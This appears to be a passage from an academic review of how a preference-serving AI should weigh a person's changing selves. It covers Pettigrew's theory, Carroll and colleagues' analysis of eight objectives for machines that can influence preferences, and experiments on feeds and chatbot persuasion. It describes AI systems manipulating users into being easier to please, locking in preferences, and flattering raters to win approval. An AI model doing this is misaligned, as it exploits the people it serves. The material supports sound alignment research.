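Pettigrew bases his argument for a weighted average on what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation, which requires a group's scores to be no further from its members' scores than necessary. He imagines three friends rating a trip to the cinema and a game of darts. Omar gives them 3 and 6, Pepijn 8 and 9, and Quentin 6 and 3. A group rating of 6 and 1 would be a mistake, because 6 and 4 is closer to each friend's scores.

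To make "closer" precise, he sets out five conditions for measuring the distance between two sets of scores. For example, adding an item on which two people agree should not change the distance. Together, the conditions lead to ordinary straight-line distance, or a measure that ranks distances the same way. A theorem then shows that some other rating is closer to every member whenever a group rating isn't a weighted average, and never when it is.

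This is a reasonable argument for averaging, but it doesn't determine the weights. In Harriet's case, it requires only that mining score between 2 and 12. It also allows a weight of one on the present self and zero on all the others, so it can't refute the view that only present preferences count.

The result can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay home, which is worth 0 to both. Maura would score a biography of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and she is 75 percent sure that the film is the biography. Noni's scores are the reverse, and she is 75 percent sure that it's the drama. If seeing the film is treated as a single outcome, each expects it to be worth 1, so averaging favors going. But if the biography and the drama are treated as separate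 outcomes, the average score for each is −1, which favors staying home.

The same problem arises for a single person whose beliefs and values change together. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. This would be difficult for Robbie, because Harriet may come to care about things that nobody has thought of yet.

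### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts almost no limits on the weights a person gives their past, present and future selves. He offers considerations for the present self to think about, most of them inspired by Derek Parfit. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit suggested that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. He later argued that the psychological connections between two selves often matter more than whether they belong to the same person.

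Pettigrew discusses three reasons to give a past or future self more weight. That self may share many of the present self's memories and beliefs, have similar values, or have made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Pettigrew thinks rationality doesn't require equal weights, though they would be simpler. They would make the Harriet of fifty years from now count as much as the Harriet who is deciding, and the deciding Harriet might feel alienated from decisions made this way.

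### Only present preferences

A simpler view gives the present self all the weight, as Russell does when he defines preferences by who a person is now. Its defenders can argue this leaves nothing out, because Harriet's present preferences over whole lives already include how much she cares about her later selves.

The philosopher Sarah Moss put a challenge like this to Pettigrew. He accepts that the challenge would be correct if utilities only summarized a person's preferences. But he believes that desires are real states of mind with different strengths, so there is still a question of how much Harriet's later desires should count. He also worries that ignoring later values would trap people in their current values.

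The two views can be equivalent for Robbie. If Harriet herself decides to give her later self a weight of 0.4, he can treat the weighted total as her present ranking of whole lives. The views differ in practice when she hasn't thought about the weights, or when someone else sets them.

### The claims of past desires

Parfit recalled that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, and that this desire did not depend on his still wanting it later. He asked whether it gave him any reason to write poems after he had lost it. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

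Pettigrew disagrees with Brandt because he thinks people can owe something to their earlier selves. His example is Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has recently decided to study physics. Her earlier selves stayed home to study while their friends went bowling, and she now benefits from what they gave up. If they did this to give her a choice rather than to be repaid later, he thinks she should give their wishes some weight.

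Even a small weight on a past self's preferences can change a close decision. Suppose Blandine now scores physics at 6 and the band at 5, but her past self scored them at 2 and 10. If her past self has weight w and her present self has weight 1 − w, physics scores 6 − 4w and the band scores 5 + 5w, so she should join the band if w is more than one-ninth.

Pettigrew doesn't accept every appeal to the past. Parfit and the philosopher James Griffin argued that past values count, using a case like that of Bill, a lifelong atheist who is dying and wants to see a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that terror is interfering with his decision. But he also describes Brenda, who converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured in a car accident. He thinks it is acceptable for her to call a priest. Robbie would have to distinguish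 between these cases based on a few words spoken at a deathbed.

Robbie can't change what Harriet used to want, so giving weight to her past selves doesn't reward him for making her easier to please. But the more weight they have, the more he holds her to preferences she no longer has.

### How each life feels to the person living it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, starts with a person who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. In Bykvist's view, what counts is how the person feels about a life while actually leading it. How they would have felt about it if they had never led it is irrelevant. With invented numbers, Harriet's choice might look like this:

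| Life | Score from Harriet if she marries | Score from Harriet if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 6 | 5 |
| Unmarried | 8 | 3 |

Whichever she chooses, she will wish she had chosen the other. But Bykvist's approach compares only the 6 and the 3, so she should marry.

Pettigrew also ignores a self's scores for lives it isn't living. He imagines one pill that makes him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and another that makes him hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. He can have the first pill followed by lemon sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate ice cream. Either way he will prefer chocolate, but he would obviously do better with the first pill and the lemon sorbet.

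The two philosophers differ over how to treat the self who is choosing. If Harriet's later self lives almost the whole of her working life, Bykvist's standard favors mining by 12 to 6. Pettigrew's formula also counts her present score of 2 for mining, which can be enough to favor the library instead.

### Being glad afterwards

A choice passes a more permissive test as long as people are glad of it once they have made it. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad of her choice, so either choice passes the test, but her later gladness is no reason to conceive now. Pettigrew thinks she should wait, because her later selves would be equally happy either way and her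 present self strongly prefers the child without the risk.

The test that judges a nudge by whether people later approve of it has the same weakness. Pettigrew reports in a paper on nudges that Paul and Sunstein themselves raised this concern. His alternative test draws on the weighted sum.

### Putting the selves on one scale

The 12 in Harriet's example means little unless her present and later selves use the same scale. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change how well it represents a person's values. If the later miner's scores were all half as large, she would make the same choices, but mining would be worth 6 to her instead of 12. With equal weights, mining would then score 4 and lose to the library.

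Pettigrew considers several ways of finding a common scale. The economist John Harsanyi proposed imagining oneself in each person's place and ranking the results. But the later self may be hardest to imagine when its values have changed most. Another approach sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Pettigrew objects that someone who kept imagining worse tortures would then raise their score for a lemon ice cream without valuing it any more.

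A third idea is to look for things that a person values equally before and after the change, such as ice cream. This doesn't work either, because an outcome that specifies everything Harriet cares about also specifies her job. If she comes to love mining, every life in which she is a miner gains value for her, with or without ice cream.

Pettigrew's own solution is to compare changes in how much a person values each option. For instance, Harriet might scale her present scores so that the library is worth 6, mining 2, and the worst job she can think of −4. After becoming a miner, she judges that mining has risen in her estimation by as much as the old gap between the library and the worst job. That gap was 10 points, so mining is now worth 12 to her. She also judges that the library has fallen by as much as the old gap between the library and mining, which was 4 points, so the library is now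 worth 2. These two judgments are enough to put both selves' scores on one scale.

Pettigrew considers this reasonable to ask of people. Getting the judgments is harder for Robbie, because he needs them before Harriet chooses, and only a Harriet who had already become a miner could make them from experience. He could ask former librarians who now work in mines, but he would then have to compare utilities between different people as well. The miners' answers would also depend on how well they remembered their old feelings, and the cold-water experiments give reason to doubt such memories.

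### Selves that depend on the choice

Combining the selves' scores is easier when every option leaves the same selves with the same values. Adding a constant to one self's scores then raises every option's total equally, so it doesn't change the decision. The scores need only a common unit, so that one point means the same for each self.

But when a choice determines which selves will exist, the selves' scores also need a common zero. The miner exists only if Harriet goes into mining. With equal weights, if Robbie adds 3 to all the miner's scores, mining rises from 7 to 8.5 and the library stays at 6. If he subtracts 3, mining falls to 5.5 and loses. The miner's preferences are the same in both cases, so an arbitrary choice of zero would decide Harriet's career. Pettigrew's method of comparing changes sets the zero, but the decision then depends heavily on judgments that Harriet may find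 hard to make.

Possible futures may also differ in how many selves they contain, though Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that they don't. That assumption doesn't suit medical or other decisions that affect how long a person lives, because weights that add up to one don't settle how much another year of life is worth. Suppose one treatment gives a patient 10 more years and another gives 60. If each yearly self scores the shorter life at 9 or the longer one at 8, and all have equal weight, the shorter life has the higher average. Adding up the scores instead gives 90 for the shorter life and 480 for the longer one, but this method would also favor a very long life that every self considered barely worth living.

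### Who sets the weights

In Pettigrew's theory, a person's present self sets the weights that her past, present and future selves get in her decisions. A machine that decides for her has to obtain those weights somehow. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the theory gives limited practical guidance because it puts so few limits on the weights.

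Burri discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can make a binding decision to give 10 percent of his pension to charity. He wants to now, but after retiring he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew favors the donation, partly because Fernando's present values get more weight than his later ones. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will later prefer the donation. The same reasoning favors the portraits, although it seems reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's morally better later values. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but someone has to decide which values are better. Russell doesn't want machines to come with one ideal set of values, so Robbie can't easily make that judgment for her. Burri also doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

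In Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman, someone must decide for another person whose wishes have changed. Pyotr, a young socialist, signs a document that will give his future estates to the peasants who farm them. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he later asks. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks Anna should keep her promise, and Pettigrew uses the story to support giving more weight to selves with similar values.

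However, similarity to the present self gives different answers at different times. It favors the peasants when Pyotr signs the document and Pyotr himself when he asks Anna to cancel it. Anna is neither of these selves, so she has to decide which self's weights to use, as Robbie would. If he always used the current self's weights, he would be following Russell's rule of acting on current preferences, which has the same difficulty with Ulysses.

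Weights that shift over time can also cost a person money. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that people who give less weight to future selves less connected to their present one can be exploited and are therefore irrational. For example, someone might pay in the morning to exchange a ticket to one musical for a ticket to another, then pay in the afternoon to swap back. Pettigrew accepts that his theory often permits such reversals but denies that they are irrational. He says that people have no particular reason to expect this sequence of offers, and that no fixed set of preferences would have served them better in every situation. His reply is less reassuring if a company's software can predict when Harriet will change her mind, because the company could then make exactly those offers.

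### Rewarding selves that are easy to please

Any fixed positive weight on future selves can give a machine a reason to change what people value. Pettigrew calls a version of this problem the Stoic objection. If two options lead to the same events, but one also makes a person's future self value those events more, the formula favors that option even though nothing else about the person's life has improved. This is true for any positive weight on the future self, as long as it is the same for both options.

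The change in values can even outweigh a real improvement. Suppose that a person's past, present and future selves all score an oppressive society at 2 and a reformed one at 4. If the person could learn to like the oppression so much that the future self scored it above 8, the equally weighted average would be higher for learning to like it than for working for reform. Pettigrew finds this conclusion intolerable.

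Reducing the weight on the later self makes such results less likely but doesn't rule them out. In Harriet's case, mining beats the library when x is greater than 2 + 4/w, where w is the weight on the later self and x is the score that the later miner gives to mining.

| Weight on the later self | Score the miner must give for mining to win |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than 10 |
| 0.3 | More than 15.3 |
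| 0.1 | More than 42 |

If Robbie could make Harriet enthusiastic enough about the mine, he could justify it with any of these weights. If scores were capped at 20, a later weight below about 0.22 would always keep her in the library. But when she is nearly indifferent between two options, a small change in her later tastes could still determine which one Robbie chooses.

Pettigrew suggests giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as approval of oppression. In milder cases, he would give a self less weight the further its values are from the present self's. He says this protects Fernando, because the more strongly his retired self wants to keep the money, the less that self counts.

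Whether this works depends on how quickly the weight falls. When the later miner has a weight of 0.4 and gives mining a 12, mining and the library tie at 6. If Robbie raised the miner's score for mining to 22, the weight would have to fall to 0.2 to keep the tie. If it fell only to 0.3, mining would score 8 and win. Gradual change is also hard to prevent this way. If Robbie recalculated the weights each year from Harriet's values at that time, he could move her toward mining in small steps, because next year's self would always be close enough to her current self to be given weight.

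A rule for weighing selves can create an incentive to change them, which connects the two problems that Russell lists separately. Carroll and colleagues note that combining one person's preferences over time resembles combining different people's preferences, with the added difficulty that a machine's actions can influence those preferences. Designers could give no weight to any self that Robbie had helped to produce, but they would again need a baseline for how Harriet would have developed without him, and Robbie would again get no credit for useful influence.

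## Whether any single objective handles preferences the machine can change

A machine that can change Harriet's preferences still needs an objective. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, compare eight candidates in the paper that introduced the DR-MDP, presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, and find a fault in each. The paper is the program's most direct formal treatment of the problem.

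### When a person's selves disagree about the best policy

Carroll and colleagues call a policy optimal with respect to θ if it gets the highest expected total when a person with preferences θ scores every step. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could come to have. In symbols, no policy π maximizes

E_π[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

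for every θ in Θ at once.

Bob's case is ambiguous. The best policy under his natural preferences never shows him conspiracy videos, but the best policy under his preferences as a conspiracy theorist always does. Harriet's case is ambiguous too, since she would book no runs if she disliked running and all four if she liked it.

Preferences can also change without creating any ambiguity. In another example from the paper, the machine can influence a person or do nothing, and the person scores the two actions like this:

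| Who is scoring | Nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| The person before the influence | 5 | 0 |
| The person after the influence | 25 | 20 |

Both the original and the influenced self prefer that the machine do nothing, by the same 5 points, so doing nothing seems clearly right. But a machine that maximizes real-time reward will influence the person at every step except the last, because the influenced self scores everything higher. Over ten steps it collects 185 points, compared with 50 for doing nothing.

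Defending the machine on the grounds that it made the person more satisfied assumes that a point of satisfaction means the same thing before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues would rather respect a judgment that the person's earlier and later selves all share.

### The eight objectives

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Gives the machine a reason to make people easier to please, as with Bob |
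| Final reward | The person's at the end | Licenses any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock those preferences in, or push the person into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would probably have had at each step without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve faster than they would have anyway, and still allows some harmful influence |
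| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the machine may not alter how they evolve | Rules out useful influence along with harmful influence, so often only inaction is left |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no thought for later steps | Still allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to know which set is correct, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
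| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Often permits nothing |

Several of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Inverse reinforcement learning, from which the assistance game grew, comes close to initial reward if people's preferences stay the same while they demonstrate what they want. So some of the faults in the table may affect the program's own tools. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches depend on strong assumptions, such as that the system can tell a person's state of mind from what it observes. If those assumptions fail, a learned reward function probably mixes preferences from different moods and different people, in which case it works like a privileged reward that nobody chose.

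It can also be hard to tell which objective a system has. Suppose a video site picks each video to maximize the predicted watch time for the whole session. The system looks myopic because it chooses one video at a time, but its predictions depend on which videos it will show next. If the company keeps retraining the system on its own results, then under fairly mild assumptions it ends up with the policy a long-term planner would choose.

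### Lock-in and the unhappy poet

Carroll and colleagues show that the intuition behind initial reward is wrong in two ways. The intuition is that initial reward is safe because a machine that always scores its actions by what Harriet wanted at the start gains nothing by changing her mind.

The first is reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him videos. If he then loses interest by chance, the machine works to restore his interest, although he no longer wants the videos.

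A robot can also lock in people's preferences by keeping them away from new experiences. The paper illustrates this with a version of Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The player enjoys delivering plates and is indifferent to carrying onions, but doing either job makes her like it more. A single onion would raise her liking for onions from 0 to ½, on a scale from 0 to 1. She might then start carrying onions instead of plates, which would count for less by her original tastes. A robot that maximizes initial reward may therefore block her from putting an onion in the pot, even when the onion would raise the team's score. A robot that maximizes real-time reward may instead block the plates until she learns to like onions, because each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so an onion lover has more to enjoy.

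The second problem is that the machine may push people away from the preferences it is serving. The clearest case is Derek, who wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. His initial preferences favor the poet's life, so the machine encourages him until he takes it up. He then dislikes it and scores it at −10 per step, a figure that Carroll and colleagues note could be made arbitrarily bad. The machine goes on encouraging him anyway, because it still scores his life by his initial preferences.

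People will disagree about Derek, since he knew what he would sacrifice and wanted to do it. A less noble example avoids that complication. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The machine can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, which raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original preferences. By his new preferences, which include the anxiety, his score is −5. The paper admits that the story is rather implausible, but the example shows that a machine can satisfy a person's initial wish exactly and leave him worse off by his own judgment.

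Privileged reward has the same weakness. If the designers decide that the ambitious Derek is the real one, the machine will turn him into the unhappy Derek.

### Approval at the end

Final reward lets a person's last self judge the whole course of events, which seems sensible because people often understand their choices better afterward. It gets the clickbait case right. With the invented numbers used earlier, a reader who still trusts the feed after five days of news scores those days at 25 in total. A reader who has just seen clickbait on the fifth day scores all five days at 2 each, for a total of 10, so the machine keeps showing news.

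But the machine may have created the final self whose preferences count. Real-time reward favors turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist only over three or more steps, while final reward favors it even over one. Showing him a video turns him into someone who scores the video at 100, while doing nothing leaves him as someone who scores doing nothing at 10. Final reward ignores his original score of −100 for the video. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence.

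Derek's case is stranger because the best policy under final reward keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him. He goes back to admiring poets and approves of a life he hated while living it, so the machine has in effect chosen the preferences by which it is judged.

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots has something in common with final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters its readers or hides its weaknesses can change how they judge it.

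### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. The name combines Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability, and a policy has to meet both conditions:

1. Every self that the person could become rates the policy at least as highly as inaction. In symbols, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ, where EU_θ is the expected total as scored by θ.
2. Among the policies that pass this test, no other is at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

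The first condition comes from the game-theory idea that nobody should be worse off for joining a deal. It also extends Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires approval both before and after, to long sequences of actions. Each self compares only its own scores, so nobody needs a common scale for the preferences of Harriet's present and future selves.

Carroll and colleagues give an example where ParetoUD works well. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor likes both careers equally, and the future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But all three versions of Taylor agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD lets the machine encourage Taylor toward either career. Constrained real-time reward would have to leave Taylor undecided, since both careers would change what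 Taylor wants.

ParetoUD doesn't determine which career to encourage, however. Carroll and colleagues leave the choice to an arbitrary tie-break and suggest that later work might find a fairer method. Until then, a machine could decide Taylor's career arbitrarily, when it might have done better to help Taylor think about the choice.

In most of the paper's other examples, ParetoUD permits only inaction. The tired Diana vetoes the nudge, even though she would be grateful for it later, and the Harriet who dislikes running vetoes the four runs.

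More capable machines also face more vetoes, so ParetoUD may let a machine do less as it gets better at persuading people. A self counts as reachable if any policy open to the machine might produce it, including policies the machine will never follow. Suppose Robbie learned how to turn Harriet into someone who despised novels. That possible Harriet could then veto his recommending one, even if he would never make that change.

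Kanwal and Tran think a rule this cautious "collapses alignment into triviality". They go slightly too far when they say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always meets the first condition, but it fails the second in Taylor's case, where every self prefers something else. Their practical complaint, that following the rule would probably often mean doing nothing, is fair.

A more surprising fault is that ParetoUD can allow harm. Carroll and colleagues write that the first condition guarantees no harm to any self, but their own table shows that ParetoUD lets the machine frighten the man who drinks too little water. Whether he aims for two, three or four units, he would rather drink two than one, so all his possible selves approve. The anxiety isn't counted because it comes with the new preferences. Each self is equally anxious under both courses of action it compares, and none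 is asked whether becoming more anxious was worth it. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess.

### The same numbers with a different story

A rule based only on the scores has to treat Bob and Diana alike, even if the right answer is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues use this to argue against any general formula. They imagine a machine that starts at random in one of the two situations, and conclude that any utility function would give the wrong answer in one of them.

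The two cases seem different because the story includes information that a table with −100 in one cell and 100 in another leaves out. Readers know that conspiracy theories tend to be false and that exercise tends to be good for people. They also suspect that the conspiracy theorist's enthusiasm comes from manipulation, while the energetic Diana seems to see more clearly. Even the judgment about Diana isn't certain, because she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

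The conclusion about every utility function is too strong if the function's output can depend on the situation. A utility function over trajectories can assign different values to a conspiracy video and a nudge to exercise, as long as the description of the world distinguishes them. Designers could write in the preferred answer for each case.

Writing the answers into the objective is easy for two cases but not for a social media feed. Almost anything a feed shows may affect a user's hobbies, travel plans or politics, and somebody would have to decide in advance which of these effects were acceptable. The designers would then be making most of the moral judgments themselves and only recording them in the objective.

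### What eight counterexamples can establish

The paper's abstract says that a straightforward solution "may not exist". The evidence supports that cautious wording but nothing much stronger. A single counterexample, even a simple one, is enough to show that an objective isn't right everywhere. But the paper refutes only eight candidate objectives and doesn't prove that every possible objective must fail.

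A theorem showing that no single objective can handle changeable preferences would first have to define failure. Any utility function over trajectories can serve as a fixed objective, so if there is a right answer in every case, some objective must express it, though that objective might be hopelessly long. The theorem would therefore have to list the conditions a good objective should meet, then show that no objective meets them all.

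All eight objectives build on sums of step-by-step scores, which can't directly reflect the value of a change in preferences. The list also omits some important candidates, such as Pettigrew's weighted average of selves and Russell's own proposal, in which Harriet's present self ranks whole lives, including her later tastes. Initial reward is the closest to Russell's proposal, but a ranking of whole lives could account for the misery Derek would feel as a poet, even if he still ranked that life first. Such a ranking wouldn't prevent lock-in if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the machine asked him.

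The verdicts on the examples are partly a matter of opinion, as the paper acknowledges. Someone who admires Derek's ambition won't count his case against initial reward. The results also depend on which examples were chosen. In the main comparison of five cases, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never receive a clearly bad mark. But four of those cases involve harmful or at least doubtful influence, and in Diana's case the paper treats leaving her on the couch as roughly acceptable, so a machine that does nothing scores well. With more examples about teachers and therapists, the cautious objectives would have looked much worse.

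Diana's numbers do support one conclusion about every possible objective. The tired Diana scores any policy that sometimes nudges her below inaction, so the machine must either never nudge her or leave her worse off, as one of her selves judges it, than she would have been without the machine. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar choice for designers in general. Designers can stick to help that is unambiguously good and risk a machine that does very little, or they can decide for themselves which influence is acceptable and risk getting it wrong. This is a real dilemma, but it doesn't prove that no acceptable policy exists, since many people would accept briefly annoying the tired Diana.

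### Later work on the framework

Most later papers on the problem add detail to the model or take the question into new settings. Kanwal and Tran split up the single θ that represents a person's whole state of mind. They track beliefs separately from preferences, which would help a machine distinguish a user it has misinformed from one whose tastes have changed. They also divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants and practical goals to a person's identity and values. On this account, when Alice asks for fast food, she may have both a craving and a commitment to her health, and may not have changed at all. This is a more believable picture of Alice, but the assistant still has to decide which layer to obey.

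*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) considers groups, whose preferences can shift because individuals change their minds or because the membership changes. An AI system could influence both. The paper also notes that DR-MDPs resemble reward machines, which define rewards that depend on what has happened so far. The resemblance matters because some apparent changes in preference are really fixed preferences about order. A diner who wants soup first and cake later hasn't changed her mind between courses, but a machine that compared only her wishes at each moment might wrongly register a change.

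The question also arises in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people who made moral judgments over several sessions. Some participants gradually relied on fewer features of the scenarios. If they had stopped paying full attention, a machine should probably learn from their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should learn from the later ones. So even before a machine has influenced anyone, its designers may have to choose between initial and final preferences without knowing why people changed.

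Economists have found a separate fault in giving the first self all the authority. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) discusses the proposal that the first self's utility can stand for a person's total welfare when the person isn't biased toward the present. Suppose the first self is indifferent between two courses of consumption, the second self prefers one of them, and all the later selves are indifferent. The course the second self prefers seems obviously better overall, since no self objects to it, but the first self's utility is the same for both. A machine that maximized initial reward could likewise pick the option that next year's Harriet likes less, although no other Harriet cares either way. Unlike lock-in, this flaw would be easy to repair with a rule for breaking ties.

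### Acceptable instead of optimal

Carroll and colleagues describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic" despite their results. People help friends, children and patients whose preferences are changing, usually in ways that everyone involved finds acceptable, and they do it without a general theory of whose preferences count. Societies also hold elections despite impossibility results about combining different people's preferences. A machine might make similarly acceptable compromises without a perfect objective.

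This is a good reason to think that acceptable behavior is possible, but a weaker reason to expect it from a machine that is maximizing something. A friend who nags Diana to exercise will notice if she is upset and probably stop, and the friend hasn't searched through thousands of approaches for the one most likely to change her. Carroll and colleagues add that the companies building these systems often have economic incentives that conflict with their users' well-being. The human comparison also gives little support to the search for a single objective, because people who are good at helping others mostly judge each case as it comes. They would leave Bob alone and perhaps give Diana a push, without having a formula for deciding.

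## Evidence that optimized systems change what people want

Bob and Diana are fictional, and the 2022 experiment on recommender systems used simulated users. Since limits on a machine's influence can block useful help too, the case for them depends partly on whether actual systems, trained to win clicks or approval, change people in the way the proponents fear. That claim has three parts:

- Using the system changes people's attitudes.
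- It changes what they want, and not only what they believe or do.
- The system makes the change because the change raises its score.

Most of the experiments test only whether attitudes change.

### Social media feeds and political attitudes

The best-known early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to results published in 2023, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments limited reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these as null results too.

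These results are evidence against feeds having a large, easily reversible effect on politics, but weaker evidence against their having any effect at all. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that the chronological feeds still contained posts that other people had found through the algorithm and reshared. The participants had also been using algorithmic feeds before the experiment began, and turning the algorithm off might not reverse any effects it had already had.

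Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this possibility by also turning an algorithm on. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X (formerly Twitter) to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, which they assigned at random. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. These are the average effects in standard deviations, with positive political scores meaning more conservative views:

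| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. That is a small change for one person, but it took only seven weeks.

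The asymmetry probably arises because people started following accounts that the algorithm had shown them. Among participants who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7 percent followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If those who switched had gone back, their chronological feeds would have contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched. This could explain why Meta's users didn't change when they lost the algorithmic feed. However, people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and the effects seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents.

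Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the content of the algorithmic feed instead of replacing it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, they used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. After three days without changes, some participants spent a week seeing far fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, while others saw more. On a 100-degree scale of warmth toward the other party, seeing fewer of these posts raised people's ratings by 2.1 degrees and seeing more lowered them by 2.5. The researchers estimate that American attitudes take about three years to drift that far. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they were reading, but the researchers found no significant emotional effects after the experiment.

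Stray and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, ran a much longer test led from Russell's center at Berkeley. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to six months of either their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives that favored material such as constructive posts or reliable news. Together, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one. The researchers found no effect on well-being or news knowledge. They received only 3,739 responses to the final survey, but found no sign that the people who dropped out were different.

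Together, the newer experiments are good evidence that feeds affect attitudes. The effects are small and depend on what the feed shows and what people were seeing before.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Chatbots instructed to persuade can move opinions further than any of these feeds did. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models that had been given this instruction. One version of GPT-4o moved people by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In a follow-up for GPT-4o a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

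That is a lasting change for a conversation that averaged nine minutes, but a human can have a similar effect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which 5,198 people talked to a chatbot about immigration policy, watched a video of a human advocate, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.36 scale points at first and 0.21 after five weeks, compared with 0.35 and 0.20 for the human advocate.

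These studies measured agreement with political statements. If a chatbot convinces Harriet that a new tax will pay for hospitals, she may come to support the tax because she has always wanted better hospitals. Her opinion of the tax has changed, but on Russell's account her underlying preferences are the same. If the claim was false, her grievance is that the chatbot deceived her, not that it changed her preferences, and correcting the error might restore her old opinion.

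### Changes in behavior without changes in preference

Behavior is no more reliable a sign that someone's preferences have changed. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with a chatbot that was trying to get them to sign a real petition. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither statistically significant.

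The extra signatures came mainly from people who had already supported the cause. The chatbot seems to have prompted them to act on a preference they already had, as a reminder might. The actions required fairly little of the participants, who were paid to talk to the chatbot, so the results may not carry over to decisions such as changing one's diet.

A lasting change in what someone watches can come from a change in the recommender system alone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyzes a platform's campaign of reminder videos for people who were active late at night. In the paper's model, the recommender initially underestimates how much some users like a type of video. The campaign shows them more of it, they respond, and the recommender corrects its estimate. It keeps showing them more after the campaign ends, although their tastes have not changed.

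The same problem affects the evidence about which accounts people followed on X. A man who starts following a conservative activist may have acquired a taste for political anger, or he may have found a writer he would have enjoyed all along. Gauthier and colleagues know whom he followed, but not which of these happened.

### Evidence about wants

Some experiments come closer to measuring tastes directly. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people listened to music and rated each song from 1 to 9. A system's recommendations shifted their ratings, and its signals that they would dislike a song had more influence when they trusted it. But people rated each song straight after hearing it, so they may have deferred to the system briefly without changing their tastes.

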